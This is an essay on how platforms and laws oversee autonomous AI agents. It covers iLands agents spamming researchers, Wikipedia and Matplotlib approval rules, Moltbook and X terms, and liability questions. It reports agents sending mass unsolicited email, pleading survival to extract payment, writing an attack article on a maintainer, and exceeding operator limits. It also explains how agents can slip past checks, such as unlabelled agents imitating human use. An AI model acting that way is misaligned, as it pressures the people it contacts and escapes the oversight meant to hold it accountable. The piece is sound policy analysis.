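A startup called PawLogic launched iLands in late July 2026. Users can create an agent with a name, an avatar and a personality without programming skills, and the agents run on models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, according to Inc. Russia's report on an article in Nature. An agent spends tokens, which here are a kind of prepaid credit, whenever it reasons, sends a message or uses a tool. If it runs out, it goes dormant. Its user can buy more tokens, or the agent can earn them by selling services. PawLogic advertised the agents as "free from constant oversight" in its press release, *iLands launches* (2026).

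By September, many agents were looking for customers by email. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes over a dozen messages in three days, offering research for about $25. One came from an agent called Leo Ashford, which had spotted a myth about the early web in a poem on the newsletter's error page. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, received roughly 40 emails in a week.

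Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reports similar experiences among other researchers. An agent asked the statistician Adrian Barnett for data on possibly fraudulent papers. He refused because the data was sensitive and he didn't know where it would end up. Another agent offered the AI researcher Toby Walsh a portrait for $20 and told him the payment was vital to its survival.

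The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". That may be true, but iLands had created a system in which agents need tokens to keep running and can earn them by finding customers. In late October, the iLands home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, still featured success stories about agents that had written to the philosophers Henry Shevlin and Toby Ord. The co-founder Lijin Chen told Nature that the company had not expected agents to seek research collaborations, but it could reasonably have expected agents with something to sell to advertise.

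Users also had some power to stop the emails. Tang says users still buy about 80% of the agents' tokens, so they could end much of the activity by no longer paying. But they would first have to know what their agents were sending.

After the complaints, iLands added an unsubscribe link, and Koebler confirmed that recipients can now unsubscribe from all iLands emails at once. Tang said the company was considering limits on how often agents could send messages. A limit on each agent would not have helped Sebo much. iLands counted 77,508 active agents on 23 October. If each sent one email a week to somebody on the same list of 1,500 well-known people, each person would receive an average of about 52 a week. To prevent this, iLands would have to count the emails each person receives from all its agents. Tang's plans also included checks for duplication across agents.

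### Four ways to check an agent

When an operator is absent, Wikipedia, Matplotlib, Moltbook and X each provide some of the missing oversight. Wikipedia and Matplotlib want a person involved before they accept an agent's work, while Moltbook and X let agents post but hold their users responsible.

| Platform | What the operator must do | What the platform can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
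| Wikipedia | Get approval for each task, after a trial | Unapproved or faulty bots, by blocking their accounts | An agent registered as an ordinary editor |
| Matplotlib | Put a person behind each code change | The code change | A person fronting for an agent |
| Moltbook | Claim the agent through an X account | Posts that fail the challenge, and whole accounts | An operator with several X accounts |
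| X | Label the account and name its operator | Most uninvited automated replies, and whole accounts | An unlabelled agent that uses the website like a person |

### Approval before an agent's work is accepted

On the English-language Wikipedia, an operator who wants to run a bot describes the task to a group of volunteers. The bot then makes a limited number of trial edits, often about 50, which the volunteers inspect. If they approve the bot, it may do only that task. It has its own account, which names the operator's account, and any administrator can block it if it malfunctions.

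A 50-edit trial works well for a script that corrects the format of dates, because its first fifty edits are a good guide to the next fifty thousand. A language model's output varies more. If an agent made a serious mistake in 5.8% of its edits, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.942⁵⁰) of completing 50 trial edits without one, and it would make about 580 such mistakes over 10,000 edits. The agent's memory and instructions may also change after the trial, in which case the volunteers would have tested a different set-up from the one that later runs.

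An iLands agent looking for paid work would have trouble applying, because it has no fixed task to approve. But the procedure depends on operators coming forward. If an agent registers as an ordinary editor, other editors can judge it only by its edits. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete a page immediately if it has clear signs, such as invented references, that a language model wrote it and nobody checked it. An agent that writes carefully may still go unnoticed.

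Matplotlib requires a human contributor who can show that they understand the code they submit. If a maintainer asks about the code, someone who merely passed on an agent's work may struggle to answer, though they could also pass the question to the agent. Matplotlib kept MJ Rathbun's change out of the library under this rule, but the rule didn't apply to the agent's article, which was on a blog that Matplotlib doesn't run.

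Both systems take up volunteers' time, as does screening newcomers on Mastodon, a social network of separately run servers, many of which ask people why they want to join. In 2025, the blogger aphyr described an apparent spam campaign in which a language model wrote plausible applications and then posted links to market research reports. Administrators easily connected the accounts because all of them were called "mrfr". If spammers avoided such mistakes, aphyr argued, moderators could not reliably reject them without also rejecting real people.

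Some agents do respect the question. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a message from an agent that had read several sign-up forms and applied to none. The agent explained that the question was there to catch agents that pretended it was meant for them. The forms therefore kept out an agent that would probably have caused little trouble but let spammers in.

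Agents from iLands contacted some Mastodon administrators without an account. TecnoAndroid's *iLands* reports that one agent, signing itself Ren, introduced itself as an AI agent that had been active for a few days and wrote short pieces about real places. Mastodon's volunteers are especially exposed to such messages because they don't have the large moderation teams of commercial networks. They can ban an agent from their own server, but this doesn't stop it from emailing them or joining another server.

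### Responsibility accepted in advance

Moltbook requires less before an agent starts. According to a copy of its January *Terms of Service* (2026), each X account could claim one agent. Because one person can open several X accounts, this rule tied agents only weakly to people even before Gal Nagli had his own agent register a million accounts. The arithmetic problem that agents solve before a post appears doesn't identify the operator either. It is meant to check that software is posting, and the answer is the same whoever runs the software.

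Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired its founders, according to Fortune (2026). Within days, the site had new terms. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, which summarises a report by The Verge, says the terms make users "solely responsible" for their agents, "whether they act autonomously or otherwise". Digital Today reports that users must be at least 13 and that the terms give agents no legal rights.

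Claw Times, a weaker source, reports that Moltbook also cancelled every login key issued before a security update and made owners complete a human verification to restore access. If this is true, it probably improved oversight more than the new wording about responsibility did. Cancelling a key stops an agent immediately, while the wording matters only once something has gone wrong and somebody can find the user.

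X changed its terms on 9 October 2026. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) makes users responsible for how they use its services, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". Read literally, this covers features of X's own services, and less clearly covers an OpenClaw agent running on someone's laptop. But X's *Automation rules* (2026) already made users "ultimately responsible" for whatever their accounts or connected applications do. If automated activity breaks the rules, X can hide the account's posts from search results or suspend the account.

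In February 2026, X blocked most automated replies sent through its API, the official channel for software. ASCII.jp's *X、プログラムによる自動返信を大幅制限 AIスパム急増で仕様変更* (2026) explains that software can now reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted the software's account. Customers with enterprise contracts are exempt. Under this rule, a charity's agent could still publish its own posts, but it couldn't join a stranger's conversation about malaria uninvited.

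An operator can avoid this limit by having the agent use X's website as a person would. Rambler's *Социальная сеть X объявила войну ИИ-спаму* reports that X may block accounts that show no sign of human use, such as touches on the screen, according to its head of product, Nikita Bier. X acknowledged that it needed more time to distinguish acceptable uses from abuse. Software can imitate taps and clicks, so this check is likely to catch simple agents first.

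By 23 October, 5,210 iLands agents had posted, interacted or updated a profile on X at least once, according to the company. That equals about 7% of its active agents. X allows automated accounts that are labelled and name their operators, so these agents did not necessarily break its rules. X can suspend an agent that misbehaves, but it usually has to notice the misbehaviour or receive a complaint first.

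### Labels and names

X's *About automated account labels* explains that the "automated" label shows that an account is not run by a human. X's *Developer Agreement* also requires a bot's profile to state who operates it, and suggests wording such as "Bot by @yourcompany". Readers can then contact the operator, though an account name is of little use if the operator has abandoned that account or opened it under a false identity.

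Someone reading a story about surviving a rape mainly needs to know whether a person lived through it, so a label would have been enough for readers of the Zurich accounts, even without the researchers' names. Shambaugh already knew that an agent had written the article about him, but he needed someone who could take it down. Email from iLands falls in between. Ren said it was an AI, and the messages to Tedium came from an iLands address, so recipients knew which company to complain to. Neither detail identifies the user who created the agent.

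Appalach AI's *Reddit Is Labeling AI Bots* says that under Reddit's March 2026 changes, approved bots carry an "App" label, while accounts that look automated may have to prove that a person runs them, for example with a passkey (a login stored on the user's device) or a biometric check. Passing the check shows that a person was present at the time. It does not necessarily reveal who that person is, and the person could hand the account to an agent afterwards.

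The Zurich researchers could probably have passed such a check. They said a person posted every comment, so Reddit would have found a person behind each account without learning that a language model was writing the comments.

Disclosure laws mostly concern whether bots and AI-written text are labeled. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. It also requires publishers to disclose AI-written text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

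Because the exception depends on approval before posting, a reviewer who approves everything in seconds could remove the need for a label without adding much of a check. The act's separate requirement of human oversight will apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, which would rarely include an agent selling portraits.

These laws would have changed little about the iLands emails, since the agents that wrote to Barnett, Tedium and the Mastodon administrators all identified themselves as AI agents. Spam law is more useful here. The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 requires commercial emails to include a way to opt out and the sender's postal address, whether a person or a program wrote them. An offer to check an article for $20 almost certainly counts as commercial, while a question about AI consciousness probably doesn't. A court might have to decide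 whether the sender was the user who created the agent or the company that runs it.

### Who answers for the damage

Terms of service are contracts between a platform and its users, and Shambaugh had no contract with MJ Rathbun's operator. If he sued the operator, a court would apply the general law on defamation or negligence, whatever a platform's terms said about responsibility.

The terms help platforms shift risk to their users. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026) reports that Meta's terms for business customers, effective 30 October 2026, make those customers entirely responsible for AI errors, and that a business that disagrees has to stop using Meta's products commercially. Operators can reasonably be held responsible for instructions they wrote, but Moltbook also supplied its own instructions and could change them without asking, and iLands decided that agents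 without tokens would go dormant. If a platform's instructions or rules contribute to the harm, it is hard to see why the user alone should be liable.

An operator's liability for an agent can be compared to an owner's liability for a dog. Owners can be liable for a bite they neither ordered nor wanted. In some places they are liable even if they were careful, while in others the victim has to show that the owner knew, or should have known, that the dog was dangerous.

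Under the stricter rule, both MJ Rathbun's operator and the organisers of AI Village would be responsible for what their agents did. Under the other rule, the case against the organisers would be stronger, because they already knew about the error-filled emails in November. MJ Rathbun's operator could say that no agent was known to have attacked a maintainer before, but operators who have read about that incident can't say the same.

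The comparison with a dog has limits, because a dog usually has one owner, who also controls it. An iLands agent has a user who chose its personality, a company that runs it and rewards it for finding work, and another company that trained the model. Each can blame the others. The user may have changed nothing after the first day, and the model's developer may never have heard of iLands.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, thinks the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but he finds it harder to say what should happen when delegation becomes loss of control (Chesterman, 2026, *They can book trips and manage work projects*). If the charity agent states a wrong price for a mosquito net, a court can treat the post much like any other false statement published on the operator's behalf. The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case because OpenAI's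 agents went beyond the limits it had set.

If liability depends on carelessness, an operator who took every reasonable precaution might owe nothing, and the victim would bear the loss. Strict liability would compensate the victim, but it would also make careful operators pay for failures they could not have prevented. The argument for it is that the operator, unlike the victim, chose to run the agent.

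Another proposal is to make the agent a legal person. Moltbook's January terms contained a mild version of this idea, since they made agents responsible for the content they posted and required their owners only to monitor and manage them. The March terms dropped that arrangement.

The main objection to personhood for agents is that it would let people escape blame. According to PawLogic, iLands agents keep what they earn, and the company's home page features one that earned $25 for a history of a railway tunnel. If that agent caused $10,000 of damage and was the only party liable, the victim could recover at most $25 from those earnings, and the user could then create another agent.

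Making AI agents legal persons and requiring each to have insurance would add little to a simpler rule that operators must be insured. Supporters could reply that companies are legal persons too, and that the insurance would give victims someone to claim from even if nobody could find the operator. But a person would still have to buy the policy, and an insurer would want to know who that person was and how they supervised the agent.

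### What traceability costs everyone else

A platform that requires every agent to have a named operator has to find the agents whose operators ignore the rule, which means examining ordinary people's accounts too. Suppose 1% of a million accounts are undeclared agents, and a detector flags 90% of the agents and 2% of the people. It would flag 9,000 agents and 19,800 people, so more than two-thirds of the accounts facing an identity check would belong to people. These rates are invented, but the problem remains whenever agents are a small minority.

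The check could stop some of those people from posting. Employees who report misconduct and people who write about sexual violence often post only because nobody can connect the account to them. A database of real identities can also leak; Moltbook, for example, exposed 35,000 email addresses. A check like Reddit's is less risky if the platform learns only that a person is present and does not store their identity.

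On Wikipedia, other editors usually know a bot's operator only by a username, but they can leave a message for that account, and an administrator can block the bot if nobody answers. This is enough to stop an agent without learning its operator's legal name, but not to get compensation from the operator, because a court would need to know who they are.

A platform could require operators to identify themselves to it, keep their identities private, and release them only when a court orders it. To protect ordinary users, it could limit this requirement to accounts that register as automated or post faster than a person could. An operator's personal account could then remain anonymous, but the requirement would not cover agents that post slowly and without a label.

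Such a rule would be easiest to apply to hosted services like iLands, which may already have payment records for users who buy tokens. It would be much harder to apply to people who run agents on their own machines, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.
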